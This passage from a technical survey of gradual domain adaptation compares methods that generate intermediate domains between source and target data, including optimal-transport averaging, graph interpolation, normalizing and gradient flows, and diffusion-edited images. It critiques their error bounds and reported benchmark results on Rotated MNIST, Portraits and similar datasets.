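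GOAT's lead over CoVi is largest, at 39 points, on Color-Shift MNIST with no natural domains. CoVi scored 40.0% there, no better than direct self-training at 40.5%. Least-cost pairing recovers the shift exactly on this benchmark, but the lead shrinks to 0.4 points when four natural domains make the gaps between domains small. On Rotated MNIST, GOAT leads only with two or more natural domains. On Portraits, its lead is at most 1.5 points, and the margins of error are between 1.2 and 3.5 points.

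Even these small leads probably overstate GOAT's advantage. For Rotated MNIST and Portraits, the GOAT figure in each row is the best target accuracy among runs with one to four generated domains per gap. On Rotated MNIST, GOAT's weakest setting would still beat CoVi with two or more natural domains. On Portraits, a lead of half a point could easily come from choosing the best run. CoVi was also designed to do more than fill gaps and has several training losses of its own, so this comparison of two whole methods is weaker evidence about pairing than the random-plan test.

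Comparing GOAT with DeepJDOT helps to separate the effect of optimal transport from that of the intermediate domains. DeepJDOT uses optimal transport to align source and target in a single step, without intermediate domains, and reached 51.6% on Rotated MNIST, 65.8% on Color-Shift MNIST and 72.5% on Portraits. He and colleagues compare these results with GOAT given two natural intermediate domains, which scores much higher but uses extra data. When GOAT also has only source and target, it is 3 points behind on Rotated MNIST, 13 points ahead on Color-Shift MNIST and 2 points ahead on Portraits. Without natural intermediate domains, building a transport path is clearly better than single-step alignment only on Color-Shift MNIST.

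### Intermediate graphs

The same idea extends to graphs, where a typical task is to predict the research field of each paper in a citation network. The links between papers may differ between source and target as much as the papers themselves do. A transport plan therefore has to match links as well as features, but no links connect the two graphs, so links can't be used to measure a distance from one graph to the other.

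GADGET, the method in *Pave Your Own Path*, handles this with the fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance. Its square is

$$\min_{S}\;(1-\alpha)\sum_{u,v} M(u,v)^2\, S(u,v) \;+\; \alpha\sum_{u,u',v,v'} \big|C_0(u,u')-C_1(v,v')\big|^2\, S(u,v)\,S(u',v')$$

*S* is a transport plan between the nodes *u* of the source graph and the nodes *v* of the target graph, and *M* is the distance between their features. *C*₀(*u*, *u*′) is 1 if the two source nodes are linked and 0 otherwise, and *C*₁ is the same for the target. The first sum is ordinary transport. The second adds a penalty whenever the plan matches two linked nodes to two unlinked ones, or the reverse. The weight α sets how much links count relative to features.

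GADGET first expands the source and target graphs to the same set of nodes, with one node for every pair of a source node and a target node. It then averages the features and links of the two expanded graphs, giving weight *t*/*T* to the target. The resulting intermediate graphs lie on the geodesic, but for two citation networks with 9,360 and 5,484 papers, each would need about 51 million nodes. In practice, GADGET finds an approximate matching with far fewer nodes and adapts the classifier along the resulting graphs, using a confidence score to reduce the effect of unreliable pseudo-labels.

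GADGET can wrap around existing methods for adapting from one graph to another. It improved accuracy over applying those methods directly by an average of 6.8% on airport networks, 3.6% on social networks and 3.4% on citation networks. On synthetic graphs with large, controlled shifts, the average improvement was 36.5%. Direct adaptation did better in a few cases, and when there was no shift, the extra rounds of self-training made results worse.

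The error bound for GADGET seems to repair the weakness in the bound for GOAT, but it relies on an assumption that squared error does not satisfy. Along the geodesic, the shift term is proportional to *d*²/*T*, where *d* is the distance from source to target, so more steps lower it. This comes from assuming that the loss changes by at most a constant times the *square* of the change in the classifier's output. Zeng and colleagues, who developed GADGET, call such conditions mild and say that squared error and cross-entropy satisfy them. But if a prediction is off by 1, moving it a small distance *h* further off raises the squared error by about 2*h*, which exceeds any fixed multiple of *h*² when *h* is small enough. The benefit of more steps is thus built into the assumption, and the experiments are better evidence for it than the theorem is.

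Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning*, use the same distance but build their graphs in pieces. They partition the source and target and match each target partition with a source partition. For each match they compute a weighted Fréchet mean, which extends the weighted average to any space with a distance. To choose the matches, they use the transport plan to transfer source labels to the target and prefer partitions where each target node receives labels mostly from one class. This catches plans that mix classes, but not plans that swap two classes completely.

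The method pools the nodes of all the generated graphs instead of using each graph as a domain. At each step, it selects nodes that the classifier labels confidently and that lie close to the current domain in the classifier's feature space. Nodes from earlier domains stay in training, but they get less weight if the adapted classifier's predictions start to differ from their labels. Across fifteen datasets, the method beat the best competing method by 5.0% on average. The next table shows the average drop in performance over ten adaptation tasks from removing parts of the method.

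| Variant | Average drop, in points |
|---|---|
| Source classifier, no adaptation | 16.1 |
| Self-training without generated graphs | 8.9 |
| Each generated graph used as one domain | 4.7 |
| Partitions matched at random | 1.9 |

On average, using the generated graphs as a plain sequence of domains recovers about half of the 8.9 points that separate direct self-training from the full method, and selecting nodes recovers the rest. The results vary a lot between tasks, however. In one citation task, the plain sequence did slightly worse than direct self-training, with a drop of 5.2 points against 5.0. Lei and colleagues also set aside a fifth of the target labels for validation, which someone with a truly unlabelled target could not do.

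## Can a generative model carry the data from source to target?

A generative model can move a source dataset until it resembles the target, and it can follow curved paths that straight-line averaging cannot. But points can still end up among points of another class, which lowers accuracy. On digits rotated by 60 degrees, with no natural intermediate domains, Zhuang, Zhang and Wei (2024) reached 54% accuracy in *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Gradient Flow*, compared with 40% for self-training directly on the target.

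### What a flow is

Most of these models are flows. A flow assigns a velocity to every point at every moment:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v(x,t)$$

A neural network computes the velocity *v*. A source point starts at time 0 and moves with this velocity, in practice in many short steps, until time 1, when it should lie among the target data. Stopping every point at a time in between, such as 0.5, gives an intermediate domain, so one trained flow can supply any number of them.

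GOAT uses optimal transport to choose a partner for each point, then draws a straight line to it. A flow needs no pairing, and its paths can bend. On the circle of radius 1, the velocity (2π/3)·(−*x*₂, *x*₁) rotates every point by 120 degrees in one unit of time. Halfway through, the points are still at distance 1 from the centre, whereas the straight-line midpoints were at 0.5. If the velocity is smooth, two points that start in different places never meet, so the collision in the four-point example, where a bad pairing put the midpoints of A and B on the same spot, cannot happen.

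A flow that can bend can also bend the wrong way. The velocity −(π/3)·(−*x*₂, *x*₁) turns the circle by 60 degrees in the opposite direction and produces the same unlabelled target with every label reversed. A training objective that only compares the moved data with the unlabelled target gives both flows the same score, so a method needs something else to choose between them.

### A chain back to known classes

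Sagawa and Hino (2022), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Normalizing Flows*, used a continuous normalizing flow, which also tracks the density of the data along the route. They put all the domains on one timeline, with the source at time 1, any natural domains next in order, and the target at time *K*. Time 0 holds an artificial distribution with one round Gaussian cluster for each class.

The method classifies a target point by running the flow backwards. The point passes through the intermediate domains and the source into the artificial distribution, where it takes the class of the nearest cluster centre. The method uses no self-training or pseudo-labels.

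Training maximises the likelihood of the real data, meaning the density that the model assigns to them. If *x*ₜ is the position of a point at time *t*, the density changes along its path according to

$$\log p_t(x_t) = \log p_{t-1}(x_{t-1}) - \int_{t-1}^{t} \mathrm{Tr}\left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial x}\right) dt$$

The trace Tr measures how fast the flow spreads out the points around *x*. For example, if a flow on a line doubles all distances, the density halves and its logarithm drops by log 2.

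For a labelled source point, the starting density is that of its own class's cluster, so training teaches the flow to send each source class to the right place. For the other domains there are no labels, and nobody knows the density of the neighbouring domain either. Sagawa and Hino estimate that density from the distance δ between the moved point and its *k*-th nearest real neighbour. A short distance means many real points nearby. For an unlabelled point from domain *j*, the quantity to maximise is

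$$\log\Big\{\frac1C\sum_{s=1}^{C}\mathcal N(x_0\mid\mu_s,I)\Big\} \;-\; \sum_{t=2}^{j} d\,\log \delta_{t-1}(x_{t-1}) \;-\; \int_0^j \mathrm{Tr}\left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial x}\right)dt$$

where *C* is the number of classes, μₛ is the centre of cluster *s* and *d* is the number of dimensions. The first term rewards ending in any of the class clusters, and the second rewards passing close to real data in every earlier domain.

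Neither term depends on the class of the point. A target cluster of 3s that lands on the source cluster of 8s scores as well as one that lands on the 3s. Natural domains keep the flow from matching clusters to the wrong class, because it has to move the data only a short distance each time. On Block, a toy dataset with five classes and two natural domains, target accuracy was 99.9%. Without the natural domains, it was 18.1%, slightly worse than guessing.

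Sagawa and Hino also prove an error bound:

$$L_K \le L_1 + \frac{M}{\sqrt2}\sum_{t=2}^{K}\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}\big(p_t^*\,\|\,p_{t-1}\big)}$$

Here *L*ⱼ is the expected loss on domain *j*, *M* is the largest possible loss, and *p*ₜ* is the distribution of domain *t* after the flow has carried it back by one step. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. According to the bound, a flow that reproduces each earlier domain exactly should do as well on the target as on the source.

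The circle example contradicts this. Turning the target back by 120 degrees reproduces the source's input distribution exactly, and so does turning it forward by 60. The bound gives both flows the same guarantee, yet the second gets every label wrong. The proof errs in its use of covariate shift, the assumption that a fixed location has the same label in both domains. The proof needs each target point to have the same label as the source points at the place where the flow puts it, which covariate shift does not imply.

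Flows do have an advantage over straight lines when the data lie on curves. On the two-moons dataset (two interlocking crescents), Sagawa and Hino's flow produced reasonable intermediate shapes, while optimal transport did not. A likely reason is that straight lines cut across the bend of a crescent, and the optimal pairing can match points at the end of one crescent to points on the other. However, this comparison is only a plot of one toy dataset.

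On the same dataset, the result depended heavily on design choices. A discrete flow, which moves the data with a few fixed transformations instead of a continuous velocity, failed to carry the intermediate crescents to the source. A continuous flow also failed when Sagawa and Hino replaced the nearest-neighbour estimate with a mixture of 30 Gaussians fitted to each domain.

Zhuang and colleagues report accuracy comparable or superior to eight baselines on real datasets with a single natural intermediate domain each, including Rotated MNIST, Portraits, fashion images and measurements of molecules. The gain was clearest on Rotated MNIST, where the gap between source and target is widest. The gain was small when they ran the flow on source and target only. Accuracy was 62.6% for a 45-degree rotation and 42.2% for a 60-degree rotation, about 2 points more than direct self-training in each case.

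The amount of computation also limits the method. Each point of domain *j* must pass through all the domains before it, so one pass over *K* domains takes *K*(*K* + 1)/2 steps between neighbouring domains. That is 3 steps for source and target alone, and 21 with four natural domains in between. Sagawa and Hino therefore recommend ordinary gradual self-training when there are many closely spaced natural domains. These flows also work poorly on data that fill only a thin part of their space, as images do, so Sagawa and Hino first compress each dataset with UMAP, using the source labels.

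### GGF and labels that travel with the points

Zhuang and colleagues' method, GGF ("gradual domain adaptation via gradient flow"), works in the other direction, pushing labelled source points towards the target. Each point keeps its true label, and after every few pushes the classifier trains on the moved points with these labels.

For a point *x* with label *y*, one push is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \underbrace{\eta_1 s_\pi(x_t) + \sqrt{2\eta_1}\,\xi}_{\text{towards the target}} \;-\; \underbrace{\eta_2 \nabla_x L(x_t,h_t,y)}_{\text{keep the label}} \;+\; \underbrace{\eta_3 v_\theta(x_t)}_{\text{limit the noise}}$$

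The three step sizes η set the strength of each part.

**The first part** is a Langevin step, a standard way to draw samples from a distribution. The score *s*π(*x*) is the direction in which the log-density of the target rises fastest, and ξ is random Gaussian noise. If the target is a bell curve with mean 4 and variance 1, its score at *x* is 4 − *x*. With η₁ = 0.03, the value used on Portraits, a point at 0 moves 0.12 to the right on average, plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.24. It takes about 23 steps to halve the average distance from the mean. Without the noise, every point would converge to the peak instead of spreading out in a bell curve.

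The target's true density is unknown, so a network has to learn the score from samples. Zhuang and colleagues add Gaussian noise with variance σ² to each target point *x* to get a noisy point *x̃*, then train the network to output (*x* − *x̃*)/σ², which points back toward *x*. This technique, denoising score matching, is also used to train diffusion models.

**The second part** uses the current classifier *h*ₜ to discourage label switching. Its loss is

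$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(h_t(x),y\big) + \lambda\,H\big(h_t(x)\big)$$

The cross-entropy CE is high when the classifier assigns the point a class different from its carried label, and the entropy *H* is high when the classifier is undecided. Moving the point against the gradient of *L* pushes it deeper into the region of its own class.

The third part is a rectified flow, which a network learns by regression. Each training example pairs a random source point with a random target point and picks a random position on the line between them, where the network learns to predict the displacement from source to target. Following the learned velocity keeps points near the paths between real data when the noise would otherwise scatter them.

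Langevin steps alone bring the data steadily closer to the target in Wasserstein distance. Adding the classifier term makes the distance shrink and then grow, presumably because points keep moving away from the decision boundary after they reach the target. GGF therefore checks the distance at intervals and stops when it no longer falls, which requires no target labels.

#### Why carried labels replace pseudo-labels

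Errors in pseudo-labels can accumulate from step to step. A label carried along with its point starts out correct and is never reassigned, but it can become misleading if the point moves into another class's region.

Zhuang and colleagues compared self-training with carried labels, dividing a fixed total number of pushes into many small domains or a few large ones. On 60-degree digits, self-training did badly with many domains, where it had to predict labels many times. On Portraits, self-training with a low confidence threshold did better with many domains, but carried labels did better and were more stable with fewer. Training only once, on the final moved data, was worse than training along the way, so GGF benefits from gradual steps.

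The results below remove parts of the push, with averages over repeated runs.

| Parts of the push | Portraits | 45° digits | 60° digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the target only | 82.7% | 66.2% | 47.0% |
| Plus keeping the label | 84.0% | 66.9% | 53.2% |
| Plus limiting the noise | 84.6% | 67.5% | 50.8% |
| All three | 86.2% | 67.7% | 54.2% |

The Langevin part gives most of the gain over the source classifier, which scored 76.5%, 57.1% and 37.5%. The classifier term adds little at a rotation of 45 degrees and 6 percentage points at 60 degrees. This fits the term's purpose of keeping samples in their class, since samples that move farther have more chances to switch.

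The classifier term's step size, η₂, is also the most harmful to set wrongly. In the Portraits experiments, raising η₂ by half lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 74.5%, and quadrupling it lowered accuracy to 68.0%, well below the source classifier. Halving η₁ lowered accuracy to 79.2%, while changing η₃ by up to a factor of four in either direction made little difference. When the classifier term dominates, points move away from the old boundary instead of towards the target. GGF therefore adjusts the step sizes on Portraits and the digits to reduce the final Wasserstein distance, which rules out such settings without using target labels.

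#### Where carried labels still go wrong

The classifier term can keep a point's label correct only if the current classifier is right about the region the point is moving into. On the circle with a 120-degree turn, the target clusters are at 120 degrees for class A and 300 degrees for class B. A class A source point at 0 degrees is much closer to the cluster at 300, so the score pulls it there. The source classifier assigns that whole side of the circle to class A, so the classifier term does not oppose the move. Every class A point arrives at the class B cluster still labeled A, and the classifier trains on wrong labels that it is confident in.

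GGF's error bound does not cover label switching, because it assumes that the last generated domain and the target have the same labelling rule. It also assumes that the negative log-density of the target is strongly convex, which implies a density with a single peak. A target with one cluster for each class has several peaks, so the bound excludes most of the problems people would want to use the method for.

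GGF improved accuracy on larger image datasets, but it added little when the features were already good. Zhuang and colleagues applied it to features from networks that other methods had adapted. On Office-Home, it raised average accuracy from 70.9% to 73.1% with features from an adaptation method called RSDA, but only from 73.1% to 73.6% with CoVi's features.

On VisDA, GGF raised RSDA's accuracy from 75.8% to 77.6%. The gain came from one of the twelve classes, people, where accuracy rose from 44.8% to 70.0%. The other eleven classes lost 0.4 points on average. Accuracy on knives was below 1% with the RSDA features, and GGF did not change that. If the features already mix knives with another class, a flow in the same feature space has no information to separate them.

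### E-SUOT and the target's density

GGF depends on a learned score, which is hardest to learn where source points begin, because few target samples lie there and the network has to extrapolate. *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* makes this its main objection to earlier flows. Estimating a density from samples alone is ill-posed, since many densities fit the same samples, and an inaccurate estimate can drive points into areas with hardly any target data. In the paper's small demonstration, points that followed an estimated score ended farther from the real target samples than points that followed a directly learned map.

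The proposed replacement is E-SUOT ("entropy-regularized semi-dual unbalanced optimal transport"), which builds each intermediate domain without an explicit density. It starts from a known equivalence. A short run of the gradient flow that GGF simulates gives approximately the same result as solving

$$p_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\rho}\; \frac{1}{2\eta}W_2^2(\rho,p_t) + \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,p_T)$$

The new distribution should resemble the target *p*<sub>*T*</sub>, but the formula penalizes any movement away from the current distribution. A small η makes this penalty large and the step short.

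This still contains the target's density, inside the KL term. Convex duality removes it by introducing a function *w* that gives every location a value. The problem becomes

$$\sup_w\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_t}\Big[\inf_{M}\tfrac{1}{2\eta}\|M(x)-x\|^2 - w(M(x))\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_T}\big[f^*(-w(x))\big]$$

where *M* is the map that moves the points and *f** is a fixed function, e^(−*w*−1) in the KL case. The last term becomes very large if *w* is low where target data lie, so *w* learns high values there and low values elsewhere. The map *M* then sends each point to a place with a high value that is not too far away. Both distributions appear only inside averages, which samples can approximate.

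Training *w* and *M* against each other is unstable, for the same reason adversarial training is difficult in general. There can also be more than one best map. If a source cluster lies exactly halfway between two target clusters, as it does when the circle is turned by 90 degrees, both destinations are equally good.

E-SUOT therefore adds an entropy term of strength ε, which eliminates *M* from the first stage:

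$$\inf_w\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_T}\big[f^*(-w(x))\big] + \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim p_t}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_T}\exp\left(\frac{w(x)-\frac{1}{2\eta}\|x-x_t\|^2}{\varepsilon}\right)\right]$$

Each step then has two ordinary minimisations, in which one network learns *w* and a second learns the map with *w* fixed. The map moves all the points, the classifier trains on them, and the procedure repeats from their new positions. This problem has a unique solution, up to normalisation of *w*, but that solution need not be correct. As with GGF, source points keep their labels, but unlike GGF, no term discourages a point from entering another class.

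The E-SUOT experiments used the UMAP features that Zhuang's team had prepared for GGF, and Zhuang co-authored both papers, but the same baselines have different scores in the two papers (see the table). None of the rows in the table uses natural domains.

| Method | Portraits, GGF paper | Portraits, E-SUOT paper | 45°, GGF paper | 45°, E-SUOT paper | 60°, GGF paper | 60°, E-SUOT paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
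| Source classifier | 76.5% | 71.2% | 57.1% | 58.4% | 37.5% | 36.8% |
| Self-training on target | 77.0% | 77.4% | 60.2% | 58.7% | 39.8% | 39.9% |
| GOAT | 83.2% | 74.9% | 61.5% | 65.0% | 46.3% | 37.2% |
| Normalizing flow | 84.6% | 80.0% | 62.6% | 57.6% | 42.2% | 41.8% |
| GGF | 86.2% | 83.4% | 67.7% | 57.7% | 54.2% | 40.8% |
| E-SUOT | | 86.4% | | 72.1% | | 51.0% |

In its own experiments, E-SUOT beats the next-best method by 7 points on digits rotated by 45 degrees and by 60 degrees. Compared with the published GGF figures, it ties on Portraits, leads by 4 points at 45 degrees and trails by 3 at 60 degrees. The two sets of experiments must differ in more than the adaptation method, because the source classifier's accuracy before adaptation differs by 5 points on Portraits. GGF is also sensitive to its step sizes, and a re-run with poorer settings could lose 10 points. E-SUOT leads in both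 comparisons only at 45 degrees.

The ablations point to another weakness. With adversarial training instead of the entropy term, accuracy fell to 74.8% on Portraits and to about 35% on 60-degree digits, slightly below the source classifier. Replacing the KL divergence with other standard divergences gave 79.8% to 81.2% on Portraits and about 60% on 45-degree digits, where the source classifier already reaches 58.4%. Almost the whole gain at 45 degrees therefore depends on choosing the right divergence, and someone without target labels would need another way to identify it.

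On Office-Home, E-SUOT with CoVi's features averaged 73.5%, compared with 73.1% for CoVi alone and 72.9% for GGF in the same experiments. The choice of flow seems to matter little here, since E-SUOT, GGF and four other methods all scored 67.6% from clip art to art and 67.4% from product pictures to art. These algorithms are very different, so the features and initial classifier probably determine most of the result.

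### FlowGDA and velocity regression

FlowGDA, the method of Huang and colleagues, trains its flows entirely by regression, like the rectified flow inside GGF. For neighbouring domains *l* and *r*, it takes a feature vector *z*ₗ from one and *z*ᵣ from the other, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|u_\theta(z_t,t) - (z_r-z_l)\big\|^2, \qquad z_t = (1-t)z_l + t z_r$$

Training needs no simulation of paths, no density estimate and no adversary, which makes it much simpler than the alternatives.

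The batches match points without regard to class, as mixing random pairs does, but plain regression partly corrects for this. Where several lines pass through the same place at the same time, the network can only learn their average direction, so the resulting paths do not cross. In the four-point example, A starts below B, and the target points lie at heights 1 and 3. If each point is a small cloud, random pairing sends half the lines from A to height 3. The learned flow still keeps A below B and takes it to its correct partner at height 1.

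FlowGDA changes the regression in a way that undermines this repair. Its network also receives the destination *z*ᵣ as an input, together with the positions of the two domains in the sequence. But then the answer follows from the inputs by arithmetic:

$$z_r - z_l = \frac{z_r - z_t}{1-t}$$

A network that has learned this formula predicts perfectly for any pairing, even one that matches every 3 with an 8. A low regression loss is therefore not evidence that the flow has found how one domain turns into the next. Huang and colleagues report that removing these extra inputs lowers accuracy by 1.5 points on average, so the inputs help, but it is unclear how.

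FlowGDA uses the source labels through a second flow, which moves source features into the current domain. The moved features keep their labels, and the fixed source classifier must still classify them correctly. Training alternates between fitting the two flows with the encoder frozen and updating the encoder with the flows frozen. As training proceeds, the distance the features are moved grows gradually from zero to its full value. GGF retrains the classifier and leaves the features unchanged, whereas FlowGDA changes the features and keeps the classifier fixed.

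FlowGDA's reported accuracies are high, at 97.0% on Rotated MNIST, 99.2% on Color-Shift MNIST, 87.6% on Portraits and 76.1% on Cover Type. The best gradual baselines in the same table reach 90.6%, 91.8%, 84.8% and 73.5%. However, the baselines come from different set-ups. The normalizing flow's figures, 62.6% on Rotated MNIST and 84.6% on Portraits, match those that Zhuang and colleagues obtained without any natural domains, whereas FlowGDA trains on an ordered sequence of them. The table also omits STDW, which Huang co-wrote, and its published accuracy of 97.6% on Rotated MNIST.

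In the ablation, removing the loss that uses source labels lowers accuracy by only 2.3 points on average, and accuracy on Rotated MNIST is still 95.0%. Without that loss, the encoder adapts only by making the regression easier. This objective uses no class information, and the formula above can satisfy it for any pairing. Something else must therefore explain most of the accuracy, most likely the natural domains, although the ablation does not isolate them.

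FlowGDA needs intermediate domains. Huang and colleagues list missing, unordered or abruptly changing domains among its limitations, and their one test without intermediate domains gave the worst accuracy. FlowGDA can therefore make better use of a given sequence, but it offers little to someone who has none.

### Generating intermediate images

All of these flows move feature vectors, often with only a few dimensions. Generating whole images is harder, but the approach is older and a person can look at the images it produces.

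In 2019, Gong, Li, Chen and Van Gool published DLOW, an image-translation network with an adjustable number between 0 and 1 that sets how far a source image moves towards the target style. At low values a computer-game street scene keeps most of its look, and at high values it resembles a real photograph. The objects stay in place, so the source annotations remain usable at every setting. In 2020, Hsu and colleagues used a single intermediate domain for object detection, made by translating source images into the target style. They adapted a detector from the source to the translated images, and then from those to the real target.

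*Zero Shot Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation by Synthetic Data Generation* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2025) adds a diffusion model to this approach to handle a harder problem, in which there are no target images. The method, SDGPA, starts from annotated street photographs taken in clear daylight and a short text such as "make it rain". The task is semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as road, car or sky to every pixel, so even a small displacement of a kerb or a pedestrian makes part of the annotation wrong.

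Earlier work had edited whole images with diffusion models, which sometimes dropped small objects or invented new ones. Luo and colleagues observed that InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits pictures on instruction, preserves layouts better on patches of the size it was trained on. They resize each photograph so that its shorter side matches that size, and then build two datasets:

- For the **intermediate domain**, they crop one random patch, edit it according to the text, and paste it back in the same place. The rest of the photograph stays as it was.
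- For the **synthetic target domain**, they divide the photograph into patches that do not overlap, edit all of them, and reassemble the picture.

Each dataset contains one edited version of each of the 2,975 source training photographs, with the original annotations. The segmentation network first trains for 100 passes on the source and intermediate images together. It then trains for only 65 passes on the intermediate and synthetic target images, because networks tend to learn the consistent patterns in their data before they memorise the errors.

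The intermediate images show a clear street with a rectangle of full rain in it, and no part of any image shows light drizzle. This resembles the almost useless sequence in which Kumar and colleagues swapped in fully rotated digits a few at a time. DLOW's adjustable setting comes closer to a gradual shift.

The jump does less damage in SDGPA because the labels come from the source annotations instead of an earlier classifier. The intermediate images probably help for other reasons. They vary the training data and keep a large share of real pixels with exact annotations in every batch. In early experiments, Luo and colleagues found that training on synthetic images alone did worse than training on a mix of real and synthetic images.

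They tested the method from day to night, from clear weather to snow, rain and fog, and from real streets to video game streets, and report better results than earlier methods that use no target images. The results still depend on the editing model. Too weak an edit leaves the image in the source style, and too strong an edit destroys its content, so each kind of shift needed its own settings. Instructions that had appeared in the editing model's training data also worked better than others. The only information about the target is a text description, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a considerable gap remains between their synthetic target and real images. Without target images in training, the method cannot measure or correct for that gap.

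## How do generated steps compare with natural ones?

Generated domains work as well as natural ones when the shift follows a straight line in the space where a method averages its data. On other shifts, natural domains raise accuracy far more, and generated domains help mainly by filling the short gaps between natural ones. The best evidence comes from He and colleagues, who tested every combination of zero to four natural domains and zero to four generated domains in each gap on the four standard benchmarks.

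### Four generated domains against four natural ones

The table gives target accuracy with 95% confidence intervals over five runs. In the generated-domains column, GOAT generated the intermediate domains using only the source and target. The other two columns show plain self-training, either directly on the target or through the natural domains.

| Benchmark | No intermediate domains | Four generated only | Four natural only |
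|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 50.3% ± 0.7 | 47.5% ± 2.8 | 75.5% ± 2.0 |
| Color-Shift MNIST | 40.5% ± 5.5 | 79.1% ± 3.0 | 77.4% ± 7.2 |
| Portraits | 73.3% ± 1.3 | 74.2% ± 2.5 | 82.0% ± 1.4 |
| Cover Type | 63.0% ± 2.3 | 66.5% ± 2.0 | 67.7% ± 1.7 |

On Color-Shift MNIST, the intervals show no clear difference between natural and generated domains. On Rotated MNIST, natural domains add 25 points and generated ones add nothing. On Portraits, natural domains add 8.7 points and generated ones add 0.9. The Cover Type results are harder to interpret because they span less than 5 points in total, and the interval for generated domains overlaps both of the others.

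The four generated domains give the same accuracy as four or more natural domains on Color-Shift MNIST, between one and two on Cover Type (where one gives 65.9% and two give 66.9%), and about one on Portraits (74.5%). On Rotated MNIST, they give the same accuracy as using no natural intermediate domains.

Only Portraits and Cover Type have natural intermediate data, meaning data collected from the world. The intermediate images in both digit benchmarks are computed, like GOAT's, but they are made by rotating or brightening digits, and the people who made them knew the rule behind the shift.

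### Replacing generated domains with natural ones

Adding four domains, whether natural or generated, changes both the number of steps and their quality. The same experiments also allow a comparison at exactly three intermediate domains, because one natural domain with a generated domain on each side also makes three.

| Benchmark | Three generated | One natural, two generated | Three natural |
|---|---|---|---|
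| Rotated MNIST | 48.2% ± 2.7 | 55.2% ± 2.6 | 66.3% ± 2.0 |
| Color-Shift MNIST | 75.7% ± 3.8 | 74.7% ± 5.3 | 73.9% ± 7.6 |
| Portraits | 73.6% ± 2.5 | 76.4% ± 1.3 | 80.7% ± 2.3 |
| Cover Type | 66.2% ± 2.1 | 68.5% ± 2.0 | 66.9% ± 1.3 |

On the digit benchmarks, the natural domains are evenly spaced, so all three sequences place their domains a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along the shift. Replacing generated domains with natural ones raises accuracy by 18 points on Rotated MNIST but changes it by no more than 2 points on Color-Shift MNIST. The mixed sequence is best on Cover Type, but its lead is about the size of the margins of error.

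On Portraits, natural domains give GOAT more photographs. Each domain contains 2,000 images, so GOAT has 4,000 photographs without natural domains, all from the two ends of the century, and 12,000 with four of them. GOAT can generate thousands of extra points per step, but they are all averages of the original 4,000. If a hairstyle was fashionable only in the 1950s, no average of a 1920s portrait and a 2010s portrait will contain it.

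### Why a brightness shift is easy and a rotation is hard

In Color-Shift MNIST, averaging a digit with its brightened copy follows the real path exactly. GOAT averages the outputs of the network's second layer instead of pixels, but this changes little. A convolution is a weighted sum, so adding a constant to all pixels adds a constant to its output, except near the image border. The network's other operations make the real path somewhat curved, so the averages don't follow it exactly.

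Averaging an image of a digit with a rotated copy gives two faint strokes where the natural domain has a single stroke between them. But if the rotation moves the stroke by less than its own width, the two faint strokes overlap and look much like that single stroke.

We can estimate when generated domains should start to help by comparing how far a rotation moves the outer parts of a digit with the width of its strokes. MNIST digits fill a box 20 pixels wide, so their outer parts are about 10 pixels from the centre, and their strokes are roughly two or three pixels wide. A 45-degree turn moves the outer parts 7.7 pixels, far more than a stroke's width. One natural domain reduces the gap to 22.5 degrees, or 3.9 pixels of movement. Two reduce it to 15 degrees and 2.6 pixels, and four to 9 degrees and 1.6 pixels. Generated domains should therefore start to help when there are about two natural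 domains, because the movement is then about a stroke's width.

The next table shows that they do. Each entry is GOAT's accuracy averaged over its four settings (one, two, three or four generated domains per gap) minus the accuracy with natural domains alone, in percentage points. Averaging avoids the bias of reporting only the best setting.

| Natural domains | Rotated MNIST | Color-Shift MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
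|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | +27.6 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 | +25.5 | +1.4 | +2.9 |
| 2 | +6.8 | +18.0 | +1.5 | +2.2 |
| 3 | +7.6 | +13.5 | +0.9 | +1.9 |
| 4 | +8.7 | +12.2 | +0.7 | +1.5 |

The largest gain on Rotated MNIST, from 75.5% to 86.4% accuracy (±2.0 for both), comes with four natural domains and three generated ones in each of the five gaps. With four generated domains per gap, accuracy is 82.7%, so some of the 10.9-point gain probably comes from picking the best of four noisy results.

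Generated domains become more useful as natural ones are added only on Rotated MNIST. On Color-Shift MNIST their benefit shrinks, because the natural domains lie on the same straight line and already cover part of the shift. On the two real datasets the benefit is small throughout. The claim that generated steps need natural ones therefore applies to curved shifts, and the evidence for it comes from one benchmark.

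GOAT also trains its encoder on the natural domains, so adding more of them may improve the feature space as well as shorten the gaps between domains. To separate the two effects, one could pretrain the encoder on all the natural domains but generate points from the source and target only. The published experiments don't include that run.

These results also don't settle whether generated domains could replace natural ones in a better feature space. He et al. produced convincing intermediate digits in an autoencoder's latent space, but measured accuracy only with raw pixels and the classifier's own layers, so their results don't show whether domains generated in the latent space would beat the 47.5% in the first table.

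### The natural path is the longer one

These results fit poorly with the error bound that motivated GOAT, which favours the shortest path even over the true one.

On a circle of radius 1, the straight line between a point and its copy turned by 45 degrees has length 2 sin 22.5°, about 0.765. Four natural domains divide the turn into five steps of 9 degrees, with a total length of 10 sin 4.5°, about 0.785. The natural path is 2.5% longer, so its bound is slightly worse. Yet on Rotated MNIST, the four natural domains score 28 points higher than the four generated ones.

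GOAT builds its geodesic in feature space, where the lengths will differ, but the example shows that path length is a poor way to compare generated domains with natural ones. The classifier can learn from data that look like real digits even if the path through them is slightly longer than one through blurred averages, from which it may learn nothing useful.

### Where to put a single natural domain

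Huang and colleagues tested where an intermediate dataset should lie if a team can collect only one, using their flow-based method FlowGDA on Rotated MNIST. They fixed the source at 0 degrees and the target at 60, then placed a single natural domain at different angles between them, with five runs for each angle.

Accuracy was highest and most stable when the natural domain was near 30 degrees. Domains close to either end gave lower accuracy and more variation between runs. Direct adaptation, with no intermediate domain, did worse than using one at any position tested.

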